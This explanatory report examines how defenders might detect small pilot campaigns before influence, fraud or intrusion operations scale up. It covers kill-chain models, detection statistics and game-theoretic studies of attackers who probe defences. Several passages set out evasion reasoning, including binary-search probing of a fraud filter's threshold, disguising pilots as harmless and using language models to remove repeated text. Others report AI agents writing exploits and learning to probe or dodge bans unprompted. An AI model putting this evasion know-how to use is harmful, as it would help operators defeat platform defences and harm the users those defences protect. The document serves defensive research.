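# Detecting small pilot misuse campaigns before AI-enabled operations scale

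## What a pilot campaign is and where it falls in an operation

People who run covert propaganda, break into computer networks or commit fraud online sometimes try a method on a few targets before they use it on many, much as a marketing department sends two versions of an email to a thousand customers and keeps the one that more of them open. If defenders of platforms and networks could tell which small operations would become large, they would have time to close accounts, repair a flaw or warn the likely targets while the damage was still slight. This matters more now that operators have language models, because small operations may grow quickly. Someone whose software writes posts for ten fake accounts needs little extra labour to write for ten thousand.

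### Pilots and their look-alikes

A pilot campaign is a small, live use of a tactic that an operator learns from before deciding whether to use the tactic widely. "Live" excludes rehearsal on the operator's own machines. "Small" is relative to what the operator could do or later does, so a state agency's trial may be bigger than a private fraudster's whole business. The learning is hard for outsiders to observe because it happens in the operator's head or in a private spreadsheet.

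A hypothetical group wants to spread a false claim about polling stations. It posts two versions of the claim from twenty fake accounts in one town, counts the shares for a week, and then posts the more widely shared version across the country from two thousand accounts. The week-long test in the town is a pilot, and the national campaign is the scale-up, which is a marked rise in an operation's targets, accounts, output or reach after an earlier, smaller phase.

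A pilot campaign is similar to what DISARM, an open catalogue of disinformation methods, calls "pump priming". The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* describes this as releasing content on a small scale before general release, partly to hone the message. One pump-priming technique is "trial content", described in the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0020*, in which an operator might test two headlines against each other and compare the response. Pump priming is broader than a pilot because it also includes "seed" content, which prepares the ground for a broader release without necessarily teaching the operator anything.

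Four other activities look like a pilot from outside, and one is reconnaissance. For example, the invented group might spend a month reading the town's online forums and noting which moderators approve posts without checking them. The group would learn something useful, but this isn't a pilot because it has not yet used its tactic on anyone.

Preparation also differs from a pilot, because it does not test anything. The group registers fourteen web addresses that resemble the names of local newspapers, and opens two thousand accounts that post holiday photographs for six months so that they will look established. This may be a better sign of ambition than any pilot. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind the widely used ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, separates both reconnaissance and preparation from the attack itself. Its *PRE Matrix* has one column for reconnaissance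 and one for "resource development", and places both outside the victim's systems. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Phases* similarly puts the building of people, networks, channels and content in the preparation phase, and pump priming in the next phase, execution.

A pilot can also look like an operation that failed to grow. In that case, the group posts its claim from twenty accounts in the town and hopes it will spread, but nobody shares it and the group gives up. For the first week, an observer would see almost exactly what the pilot produced. Silence afterwards does not show that there was no test, because an operator who runs a real pilot and gets a discouraging result also drops the idea.

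The last case, steady growth, is the easiest to misread in hindsight. The group starts with twenty accounts because it has only twenty phone numbers to verify them with, and adds twenty more each week as it buys more numbers. After a year it has about a thousand. The operation did start small, but nothing the group saw during that early phase changed what it did later.

Probing is contact with a target or platform meant to find out how it responds, such as scanning a network for open entry points or posting from a test account to see whether a filter removes the post. A probe can be part of a pilot campaign, or it can happen on its own years before anything else does.

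### Seven phases of an intrusion

Defenders usually locate an event within an operation by means of a kill chain, a model that divides the operation into successive phases, each a chance to detect or stop it. The term comes from American military targeting, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, adapted it to intrusions, meaning unauthorised entry into a computer system or network. The three worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and had in mind well-funded spies who return to the same victims for years. Their phases are:

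1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses targets and researches them, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote-access program together with code that exploits a software flaw, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the package travels to the target, typically as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB drive.
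4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, through a software flaw or because a user opens what they should not.
5. Installation: the code leaves a backdoor that keeps the intruder's access open.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, which gives the intruder live control.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

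None of the seven phases is for testing. The military original ended with "assess", in which a force checks what its strike achieved, but the intrusion version has no equivalent step. In this model, a pilot is a small-scale run of the whole chain. An intruder who tries a new lure on three employees before sending it to three hundred still goes through delivery, exploitation and the other phases.

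Hutchins and colleagues wrote that intruders attempt one intrusion after another and adjust to the success or failure of each. Their example was a campaign that lasted seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March, the intruders used the same exploit with new packaging and a new delivery route, and evaded the detectors that had caught them before. By June, the defenders had protection at every phase from weaponization to command and control. An outsider could read the December attempt as a test from which the intruders learned, though nothing in the account shows that they planned it as one.

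The 2011 paper makes a different point about such repetition, that an intruder who reuses tools gives the defender something to recognise. In three linked attempts in March 2009, traces of the earlier emails helped Lockheed Martin stop a later one that carried a zero-day, an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker had not yet fixed. A small early attempt is therefore useful to the defender whether or not it was a pilot. The defender does not have to determine the intruder's intention, which is a strength of the approach, but it works only if the intruder returns with some of the same tools.

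A missing phase can also affect what people record. In *Cybersecurity in practice*, Muller (2024) uses interviews and observation inside security organisations to argue that the kill chain gives practitioners predetermined categories that shape what they take a threat to be. If she is right, an analyst who files a small failed intrusion as "delivery, blocked" has probably lost the chance to ask later whether it was a trial.

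### Ten phases of an online operation

The intrusion model fits poorly where nobody breaks into anything. An influence operation is a covert effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it, and it may consist entirely of posts that anyone can read. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, proposed a chain to cover such operations along with espionage, fraud, harassment and trafficking. Both were investigators at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Hutchins had co-written the 2011 paper. Their Online Operations Kill Chain runs:

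1. Acquiring assets: the operator obtains accounts, email addresses, web domains, malware, even office space.
2. Disguising assets: the operator makes them look authentic, with stolen or computer-generated profile pictures or invented media brands.
3. Gathering information: the operator researches targets, by hand or with automated tools.
4. Coordinating and planning: the members organise themselves, in private chat groups or shared spreadsheets.
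5. Testing platform defenses: the operator sends out variants and observes which ones the platform detects.
6. Evading detection: the operator keeps sidestepping those defences, for example by misspelling words that filters look for.
7. Indiscriminate engagement: the operator posts material with no visible effort to reach anyone in particular.
8. Targeted engagement: the operator puts material in front of chosen people, through advertisements, hashtags, replies or emails.
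9. Compromising assets: the operator takes over other people's accounts or information.
10. Enabling longevity: the operator acts to survive removal, for instance by replacing closed accounts.

The list is longer than its predecessor mainly because it starts earlier. Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance, but a person who wants to research targets on social media first needs an internet connection and an account, and probably a disguise for that account. Nimmo and Hutchins note that not every platform can observe these first steps.

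Testing is now a phase of its own, the fifth of ten. The examples listed under it are posting altered versions of a forbidden image or text, posting spam at different rates from different accounts, sending phishing links to mailboxes that the operator controls, and running one's own malware through public scanning tools. Most of these are probes, or rehearsals with no victim, and they test the defences rather than whether the public believes the message. The hypothetical group with two versions of its polling-station claim was studying its audience, so an analyst would have to file its week in the town under targeted engagement, where it would look like any other small campaign.

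The model is also limited by design to behaviour that investigators can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence, and it leaves out strategic goals as matters of hypothesis. This limit is sensible for sharing evidence between companies, but a campaign is a pilot because of what the operator intends to do with the result. Investigators can record the traces of a test in the chain, but they still have to argue that those traces together show a test.

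According to *Meta's new kill chain model tackles online threats*, a news report on the talk that introduced the model, Nimmo said that a sophisticated adversary would not launch everything without first running something like an A/B test. This is an experienced investigator's expectation, and he did not say how many operators run such tests.

### Loops and skipped phases

Critics of kill chains usually object that real operations do not move in a line. The 2011 paper claimed that the adversary must get through every stage, so one successful block breaks the chain. Paul Pols, who developed a rival 18-stage model with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University in 2017, tested this claim against case studies. In a summary republished by CISO2CISO, he reports that he found it false, because attackers bypass phases along with whatever protection the defender built there. Microsoft also accepts,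 in its guide to kill chains, that attackers do not always follow every stage.

Others object to the chain's linear shape more than to its list of stages. WaterISAC's *Industry Expert Suggests the Cyber Kill Chain is Dead* reports that Kellermann, a security specialist, prefers a continuous loop because intruders often stay in a network and start again from inside it. One practitioner in Security Boulevard's *Goodbye Kill Chains, Hello Attack Sequences* (2022) observed that attacks "dead end, loop back around, and revisit parts" in ways that chains do not. This matters for pilots, which are loops by definition because the operator acts, looks at the result, and acts again.

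Hutchins answered that operations "mix and match" phases, "and that's okay", according to *Meta's new kill chain model tackles online threats*. In the published version, the links are modular and not every operator goes through every phase. This concedes that operations can skip phases, so the absence of any sign of testing is no evidence that an operation is incomplete or harmless.

Nimmo and Hutchins describe loops between operations as a "daisy-chain effect", in which the last steps of one operation run into the first steps of the next and the division between them is largely arbitrary. For practical purposes, they count an operation as new if it changes most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. This rule is reasonable for case files, but it would put a pilot and the campaign that grew from it in separate files if a careful operator discarded the test accounts, changed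 methods and returned with a new identity.

### Small in what respect?

"Small" has so far done duty for several things. An operation can be small in output (posts, emails, accounts), in targets (the people or organisations it aims at), or in reach (the outsiders who see its material or pass it on). The best-known measure of reach is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, designed so that investigators could compare influence operations while they were still running. It has six categories:

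- Category One: the operation uses one platform, and its message stays in the community where the operator planted it.
- Category Two: the message spreads to other communities on a single platform, or the operator plants it on several platforms and it spreads on none.
- Category Three: the message spreads among several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media carry it.
- Category Five: celebrities, politicians among them, repeat it.
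- Category Six: it brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A category describes an operation at one point in time, and the operation can later move up or down the scale. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm", was on several platforms with little spread in September 2014, ranked near the top of the scale in late 2016, and was on a single platform with limited spread by October 2019. The operation clearly scaled up between 2014 and 2016, but that does not show that its 2014 activity was a trial.

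A campaign can post a great deal and reach few people. A Polish network of 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes but failed to catch on and was back to zero within a couple of hours, so Nimmo puts it in Category One. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but all the reactions to its posts came from its own members, which places it in Category Two. Ranking them by volume of posts would have placed both far too high. At the other end of the scale, the Internet Research Agency covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston in May 2016 that drew fewer than a dozen people on one side and about sixty on the other. That was Category Six because the invitation encouraged people to bring firearms.

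An operation with few targets may not be meant to reach a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations designed to go viral but fits badly when AI-run personas build relationships inside a community. Such an operation could grow from five conversations to five thousand and remain in Category One. A defender watching for breakouts would miss this growth, which AI makes cheaper.

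The scale also cannot distinguish a pilot from a failed campaign. Iranian efforts on Facebook around the 2012 Republican primaries and the 2014 Scottish referendum drew little engagement, even from the communities they seemed to target. They belong in Category One whether the operators were experimenting or simply failing.

### Forward and backward rates

If investigators can identify pilots, they can measure two rates that are easy to confuse. The forward rate is the share of observed pilots or probes that preceded a larger operation. The backward rate is the share of large operations that followed a pilot or probe. The table shows invented counts for a platform that watches 10,000 suspicious operators for a year.

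| | Large operation followed | No large operation followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot or probe seen | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| No pilot or probe seen | 4 | 9,196 | 9,200 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The backward rate, the share of large operations that began with a trial, is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The forward rate, the share of trials that grew into large operations, is 16 out of 800, or 2 per cent. A company could truthfully report the first figure, but a defender who then raised the alarm at every trial would be wrong 98 times in 100.

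A pilot can be a useful warning sign even when the forward rate is low. Among operators with no visible pilot, 4 in 9,200 went on to something large, about 0.04 per cent, so in this example an operator with a visible pilot is roughly 46 times as likely to do so. Whether that justifies action depends on how serious a step the action is. Closing twenty fake accounts is a small enough step to repeat 800 times, but issuing a public warning about an election is not.

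Published cases mostly help estimate the backward rate, because investigations tend to start with an operation that somebody has noticed and work back to its origins. Nimmo writes that investigators very rarely find influence operations at the start and have to reconstruct the beginning from partial data. Missed trials would make the backward rate too low. If analysts overlooked half of the sixteen early trials in the table, it would be 40 per cent instead of 80. The rate can also be too high, because an analyst who knows how an operation turned out can nearly always find some small early episode to call a test, even if the operation had just been growing steadily. Estimating the forward rate requires a count of trials that did not lead to larger operations, and few people have a reason to write those up.

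### Three questions for any supposed pilot

A case can pass one of these and fail the next.

1. Did a pilot take place? An early small phase is not enough. There should be some sign that the operator compared results and acted on them: variants sent out side by side, a pause followed by a changed method, or internal records that describe a test.
2. Could anyone see it at the time? A trace that investigators recover two years later from a seized server gave nobody a warning. What counts is whether some defender then held the evidence and could have told it from the surrounding noise, and how much lead time that left, meaning the interval between the first usable warning and the larger operation.
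3. Did seeing it change the outcome? This calls for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) makes the argument about influence itself, that visibility is only an intermediate variable and that an effect means a change in behaviour measured against a counterfactual. The same standard applies to defenders. If a platform closes the invented group's twenty accounts and the group never returns, the platform may have prevented a national campaign, or the group may have looked at its figures the day before and already given up.

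## When testing in public pays, and why small tests are hard to see

An operator who tries a tactic on real people or live systems learns how they respond, but also gives defenders a chance to see it. If defenders recognise the tactic, they may block it before the operator has used it much. Whether a trial is worth that risk depends on how likely it is to reveal the tactic and how much the operator could learn from it.

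### Stealth, persistence and stakes

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled a simpler decision, whether to use a capability now or keep it for later. Their attacker holds a "resource", meaning some way to exploit a weakness in a particular target's computers, and decides each year whether to use it. The decision turns on three quantities:

- Stealth (S) is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
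- Persistence (P) is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it alone.
- Stakes (s) are what the attacker stands to gain in the present situation. The attacker knows today's stakes, but only the odds for later years.

Persistence is normally higher than stealth, because using a resource gives the target something to notice. Let V be the value of holding a working resource, and let w be the discount rate, which is 0.9 if a gain next year is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today. Using the resource now is worth s + wSV, the immediate gain plus the chance of having the resource next year. Waiting is worth wPV. The attacker should therefore use it now when

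s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from exposure, calculated as the extra risk of losing the resource multiplied by what it would be worth next year. V depends on how selective the attacker is. If f is the probability that a year's stakes reach the attacker's threshold, and G is the average gain when they do, then V = fG / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, where each year's stakes are a roll from 1 to 6. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the best policy is to wait for a 3 or higher. The resource is then worth 5.77 and the expected loss from risking exposure is about 2.1, slightly more than the gain from a roll of 2. If stealth rises to 0.7, the expected loss drops below 1 and the attacker should use the resource every year. The attacker should do the same if persistence is only 0.1, because the resource will probably be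 useless by next year anyway.

Waiting also makes sense when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker in the first example should hold out for a 4. But a criminal who sells stolen credit card details has much the same stakes every day, so has no reason to wait. *A matter of time*, an article on how quickly cyberweapons lose their usefulness, credits the model with reconciling strategists who expected attackers to save their best weapons and those who expected them to "use it or lose it".

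The historical evidence for the model is weak. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They judge that Stuxnet had low persistence, good stealth and high stakes, so the model predicts immediate use, which is apparently what happened. They also apply it to China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. Waiting was the better choice under the model, so they conclude that China acted too early, but the model is hard to refute if cases that don't fit it can be treated as mistakes by the actor. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are too vaguely defined to measure and that the model omits what an attacker loses when the target finds out, such as diplomatic goodwill. In the simplest version of their own model, the attacker should strike at once or never. Their model also predicts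 immediate use for Stuxnet, but they too chose the inputs after the event.

### From using a capability to testing it

Axelrod and Iliev do not discuss pilots, so applying their model to them is an inference. A pilot is a use at deliberately low stakes, and the operator accepts the price of exposure in return for information instead of an immediate gain. Suppose a campaign is worth V₀ if the operator launches it untested and V₁ on average if the operator first learns what a test would teach. The test costs c, and the tactic survives it with probability r. Testing first pays when

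rV₁ − c > V₀

The invented group has two versions of its polling-station claim, one worth 100 to the group and the other 20, but it cannot tell which is which. Choosing blindly is worth 60 on average. If a test uses resources worth 5 and always identifies the better version, testing is the better choice when the tactic has more than a 65 per cent chance of surviving. If the two versions are worth 70 and 50, the tactic needs a 93 per cent chance, because the group gains less from finding the better version.

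A harassment model in *Democratic Resilience and Sociotechnical Shocks* (2025) treats the same quantity more formally. It calculates the difference between what an attacker achieves with full knowledge of how targets respond to harassment and what the attacker achieves by planning around an estimate. The attacker should spend no more than that difference on a perfect pilot.

Greater stealth makes testing more attractive. Greater persistence can make it more or less attractive, because a long-lived tactic leaves time to act on the result but is also a bigger loss if the test exposes it. Axelrod and Iliev note that stealth depends on the target's vigilance as well as on the resource. A sensible operator would therefore run the test against a poorly defended target, where defenders are least likely to be looking.

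Exposure is also slower than the model's yearly steps suggest. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that a target has to detect the attack, find the flaw, analyse the weapon, and create and install a repair before the weapon stops working. An operator who launches the full campaign within days of a test may therefore keep most of the benefit even if somebody notices the test.

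A zero-day, or secret software flaw, is hard to find and a patch can make it useless, while a headline or scam script is easy to replace. This suggests that pilots should be more common in influence operations and fraud than in intrusions that depend on zero-days.

### Private tests and cheap labour

Operators can test in private, without exposing anything to defenders, only if they can copy what they want to test against. Some malware authors do this by installing the victim's antivirus product on a spare machine. A platform's spam filter runs on the platform's own servers, so an operator normally has to send it something to learn what it blocks. An operator can't copy a town's voters either, so finding out how they respond to a message requires showing it to some of them.

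AI agents make it easier to test attacks in private. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a venture capital firm's newsletter, relays findings from the security company GreyNoise about a single operator who used a few hundred agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and broke into a first real victim in less than four hours. The campaign launched the next morning and compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. Much of the learning seems to have happened in the lab. Even if the first break-in served as a pilot, it gave defenders less than a day of lead time.

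The same cheap labour could also increase live testing, because agents can write fifty variants of a message, post them and tabulate the responses for very little money, which lowers c in the inequality above. But the full campaign also becomes cheaper to launch, and an operator who can afford to send out every version at full scale doesn't need to choose between them first.

AI may also lower persistence, which would favour skipping the test. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that outsiders had independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws over three years, so persistence was close to 1. They predicted that more bug-hunting would lower it and bring attacks forward. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is now measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Joos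 (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, cites the security firm VulnCheck's finding that half of exploited flaws had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year before. However, only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 had confirmed exploitation. These figures are indirect evidence at best, because they measure what happens after disclosure, while persistence concerns flaws that are still secret.

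A leak during a test may also hurt an attacker more than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a software developer's account of his own agents finding an unpublished flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, a clumsy test could reveal the method to defenders, or to a rival who uses it first.

### What probing teaches

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses game theory to study attackers who learn from a defender's responses. It considers a fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts those below a secret limit. The filter may answer "review needed" on 30 per cent of transactions, and it can choose these either at random or by taking the ones closest to the limit.

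Reviewing borderline cases works better than random review against a fraudster who already knows the limit, because no transaction just below it gets through automatically, whereas random review lets 70 per cent of them pass. Against a fraudster who is still looking for the limit, reviewing borderline cases is a mistake, since every "review needed" reveals that the limit is near. The fraudster can then find it to within one part in a thousand after roughly ten attempts by repeatedly halving the search range, while random sampling would take on the order of a thousand attempts.

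This toy case exaggerates the difference, as Gaikwad acknowledges. With a single score, a fraudster who bases each attempt on the result of the last can halve the range using only acceptances and rejections. The difference remains for some filters that weigh many features at once. In experiments on seven classification tasks, an attacker who received each verdict along with the nearest input that would have reversed it needed up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used verdicts alone.

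Adversaries can also learn from enforcement. In the model in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), an adversary infers the detection threshold from the lowest-scoring account that the regulator has frozen, and then splits transfers, changes their timing or switches accounts. Enforcement still hurts the adversary, because each adjustment is a burden. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) describes a simulation with 100 honest agents and 10 malicious ones that learned from the behaviour of banned accomplices. Over five rounds of bans, the share of malicious agents detected fell from about 90 to about 75 per cent, and the system banned no honest agents. Ten agents is a very small sample, but the result suggests that learning from bans weakens detection without defeating it.

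Defenders can sometimes exploit the way attackers learn. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes a case in which the attacker uses how often defences have appeared in each place to estimate where they are. A defender who knows this can place them to mislead the attacker.

Other models address when an attacker should stop probing. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target Defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) describes a game in which each probe carries a penalty for the attacker and the defender detects only some probes. The defender can wipe out the attacker's progress by resetting the system, also at a penalty. Each side's best strategy is a threshold: the defender resets once it is suspicious enough, and the attacker stops probing once the defender's suspicion passes a certain level. The game assumes the attacker knows how suspicious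 the defender is, which is generous to the attacker. Datar and Dujardin also write that probes improve the attacker's later chances, but every probe in the game they solve has the same chance of success, so their result is about how long an attacker should keep trying, not about learning from probes.

Even so, the result fits a concern in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) that a strategic attacker may hold back when monitoring is heaviest. The paper treats distinguishing such an attacker from a naive one as an unsolved problem. In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian (2024) study a version of this problem in an economic model of war, where a larger attack may follow a small one. They find both "separating" and "pooling" equilibria. In a separating equilibrium, different types of attacker behave differently, so the defender can learn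 from the small attack which type it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, they behave alike, so the defender learns nothing from the small attack about what comes next. An operator who knows that platforms watch for pilots has a reason to make its own pilots look like the work of someone with no larger plans.

AI agents can probe without a human planning it. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, trained an AI opponent to maximise its profit in four simple economic games, with the outcome as its only feedback. The opponent learned to probe without being told to. An operator who gives agents a goal and lets them choose the method may therefore run tests without deciding to, which makes it harder to use evidence of the operator's intent to establish that a pilot took place.

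### Fifty posts and five thousand

A small test is hard to see partly because it gives defenders few chances. Suppose that defenders have the same small probability p of noticing each item in a campaign, such as a post or an email, and that noticing one has no bearing on whether they notice another. They miss a single item with probability 1 − p and miss all n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that they notice at least one is therefore

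1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that defenders notice any one item, is 0.001, they have about a 5 per cent chance of noticing something in a 50-item pilot and an over 99 per cent chance in a 5,000-item campaign. The chance reaches one-half at 693 items, when the operation is already well into its scale-up. An operator can therefore run several 50-item tests and still expect to escape notice.

Real items are not independent, since they often share text, servers or payment details. If a filter misses one post, it will probably miss the copies too. Suppose that one campaign in ten uses text that defenders' tools can detect, with a 1 per cent chance per item, and that the other nine use text the tools cannot detect. The average chance per item is still 0.001, but defenders now notice 4 per cent of the 50-item pilots and only 10 per cent of the 5,000-item campaigns. Under these assumptions, a hundredfold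 increase in size adds little to the chance of detection, because the tools cannot detect most campaigns at any size.

Repetition also creates evidence that no single item contains. Two posts with the same odd misspelling, or two accounts on the same rented server, may attract attention when neither would alone. A pilot of 50 items contains 1,225 pairs, and a full campaign of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a link, the pilot has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing one, while the full campaign should reveal about a dozen. Looking for links therefore helps the defender a lot at scale but hardly at all during the pilot. It helps early warning mainly after the first discovery, when an analyst who finds one account on a shared server can quickly find the other 49.

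When a language model rewrites every post, the repeated text disappears, and so do some of these links. But the operator may also lose the safety of reusing a template that has already passed the filter, since each new wording could be caught.

### A million clusters and a hundred pilots

Defenders also have to pick out pilots from a great deal of similar but harmless activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained why this is hard, using the example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, twenty of them from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 per cent, the figure falls to 58 per cent. If the detector raised 100 false alarms a day,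 only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be genuine.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all activity that is harmful. When nearly all activity is harmless, even a tiny error rate on the harmless part can produce more false alarms than correct ones, however well the detector catches real cases. Axelsson also cited research on operators of power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

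Suppose a platform groups a month's activity into a million small clusters of related accounts, of which 100 are real pilots. Its indicator flags 90 per cent of the pilots and 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless clusters. That produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is a pilot. A second indicator with the same accuracy greatly raises that share if its errors are independent of the first one's and the platform acts only when both flag a cluster.

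| Indicators that must all fire | Pilots flagged | Harmless clusters flagged | Share of alerts that are pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The number of missed pilots rises from 10 to 19 to 27 as more indicators are required. Independence between indicators is also hard to achieve. If both indicators react to newly opened accounts, a local charity that has just opened several will set off both. If half of the first indicator's false alerts also set off the second, about 5,000 false alerts would remain, and the share of pilots among the alerts would rise only to 1.6 per cent. Two different kinds of evidence, such as payment records and writing style, are likely to be more useful than two measures of the same thing.

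On the invented platform described earlier, the first indicator's roughly 10,000 alerts included 90 pilots. At the platform's forward rate of 2 per cent, only about two of those pilots would grow into large operations.

One response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. But waiting leaves less time to respond. A platform may find a second indicator by watching a suspicious cluster for a week, but a school facing the print-server campaign had only until the next morning.

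### Searching backwards

Investigators can avoid most of these false alarms by starting from a large operation and searching its history, but they can then mistake a chance resemblance for a test. The detection formula also gives the probability of finding such a resemblance. If an operation's early history contains twenty minor episodes, each with a one-in-ten chance of resembling a test by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. This hindsight bias can inflate the backward rate.

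Selection bias inflates the observed forward rate, the share of pilots that grow into large campaigns, because failed pilots that nobody noticed never enter the record. Suppose there are 1,000 pilots of 50 items each, and 20 of them grow into campaigns of 5,000 items. The true forward rate is 2 per cent. If defenders have an independent 0.001 chance of noticing each item, they will notice nearly all of the 20 large campaigns and can search backwards to find their pilots. They will notice only about 48 of the 980 pilots that did not grow. If they publish every case, the record will contain about 68 pilots, of which 29 per cent grew. If they publish only the cases that became important, every pilot on record will have grown into a large campaign.

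The pilots that defenders notice are also unlikely to be typical. Pilots are probably easier to notice when careless operators reuse servers and text, or when the target is well monitored. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn that defenders should not judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because a capable attacker may be waiting for a more important occasion.

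Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by deciding what counts as a test before they open the case files, and by searching the early histories of operations that stayed small the same way they search those of operations that grew. If test-like episodes turn up equally often in both groups, they are useless as a warning that an operation will grow. To find pilots that nobody noticed, investigators need data that somebody collected without knowing which operations would grow, such as continuous logs of network scanning.

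## Pilots in published reports on influence operations

The most persuasive evidence of a pilot comes from insiders, because outsiders can seldom observe what an operator hoped to learn. Without that evidence, analysts and journalists have to infer from an operation's size or timing that it was a test, and others may state the inference more confidently when they repeat it.

### A free hot dog in New York

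The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm that tried to influence the 2016 American election, appears to have run a pilot in the spring of 2015. Its staff in St Petersburg used Facebook to falsely offer New Yorkers a free hot dog if they came to a specific place at a set time. The staff then watched public webcams in Times Square to see whether anyone would come, and people did.

Polina Rusyaeva and Andrey Zakharov of the Russian business magazine RBC reported this in October 2017, after interviewing many former employees and reading Telegram messages from senior staff. The American news site Talking Points Memo commissioned a translation of their article. They wrote that the agency wanted to see whether it could organise events in American cities remotely. One worker remembered the event as "a test of possibilities, an experiment", and was pleased that it had succeeded.

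The agency ran a cheap test to answer a question, reached a verdict, and then used the tactic widely. According to Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017), it spent almost $80,000 over two years on about 100 American activists, who staged some 40 rallies without knowing who was paying them. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked "Troll Factory"* (2017) adds that the agency's American department tripled its staff within a year, to at least 80. The two English summaries that give a weekly reach disagree, although both rely on the same RBC article. Meduza reports 30 million people at the height of the 2016 campaign, and Talking Points Memo reports about 70 million.

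It is less clear that the experiment caused the growth. RBC dated the agency's full-scale American work from that day. But job advertisements for "internet operators" with good English appeared in March 2015, around the time of the event or before it. The shift ran from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m., which is 2 p.m. to 2 a.m. in New York. The agency also had accounts posing as Americans by the summer of 2014. The experiment therefore probably helped the agency decide to add street events to a campaign it already meant to expand.

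Nobody outside the agency could have used the hot dog event as a warning. Facebook had the invitation on its servers, and passers-by may have noticed people waiting for food that never arrived, but without knowing who had sent the invitation, they had no reason to suspect more than a prank. The event took place almost a year and a half before the election, but the explanation did not come until eleven months after the vote.

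The account also depends on what former staff remembered more than two years later, when they knew what had happened since and may well have described a stunt as the first step of a plan. Talking Points Memo went further than RBC in writing that the agency was carrying out "dry runs for political protests". The passage it translated describes one event with no political content, and getting people to come for free food shows little about whether they would march. Still, the staff's account is much better evidence than a resemblance that an outsider noticed afterwards.

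### The explosion in Louisiana

The purpose of an earlier hoax is much less certain. On 11 September 2014, residents of St Mary Parish in Louisiana received text messages warning of toxic fumes, while dozens of fake Twitter accounts posted hundreds of messages about a fictitious explosion at the local Columbian Chemicals plant. Adrian Chen investigated the hoax in "The Agency", a 2015 New York Times Magazine article that StopFake republished. He found that the perpetrators had also built working copies of the websites of local newspapers and television stations, made a video in which ISIS appeared to claim responsibility, and written a Wikipedia page about the disaster.

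Chen traced the tweets to a posting tool and found that a man named Mikhail Burchik had registered its web domain. Leaked documents listed a Mikhail Burchik as the Internet Research Agency's executive director, but the man Chen reached by phone denied working there.

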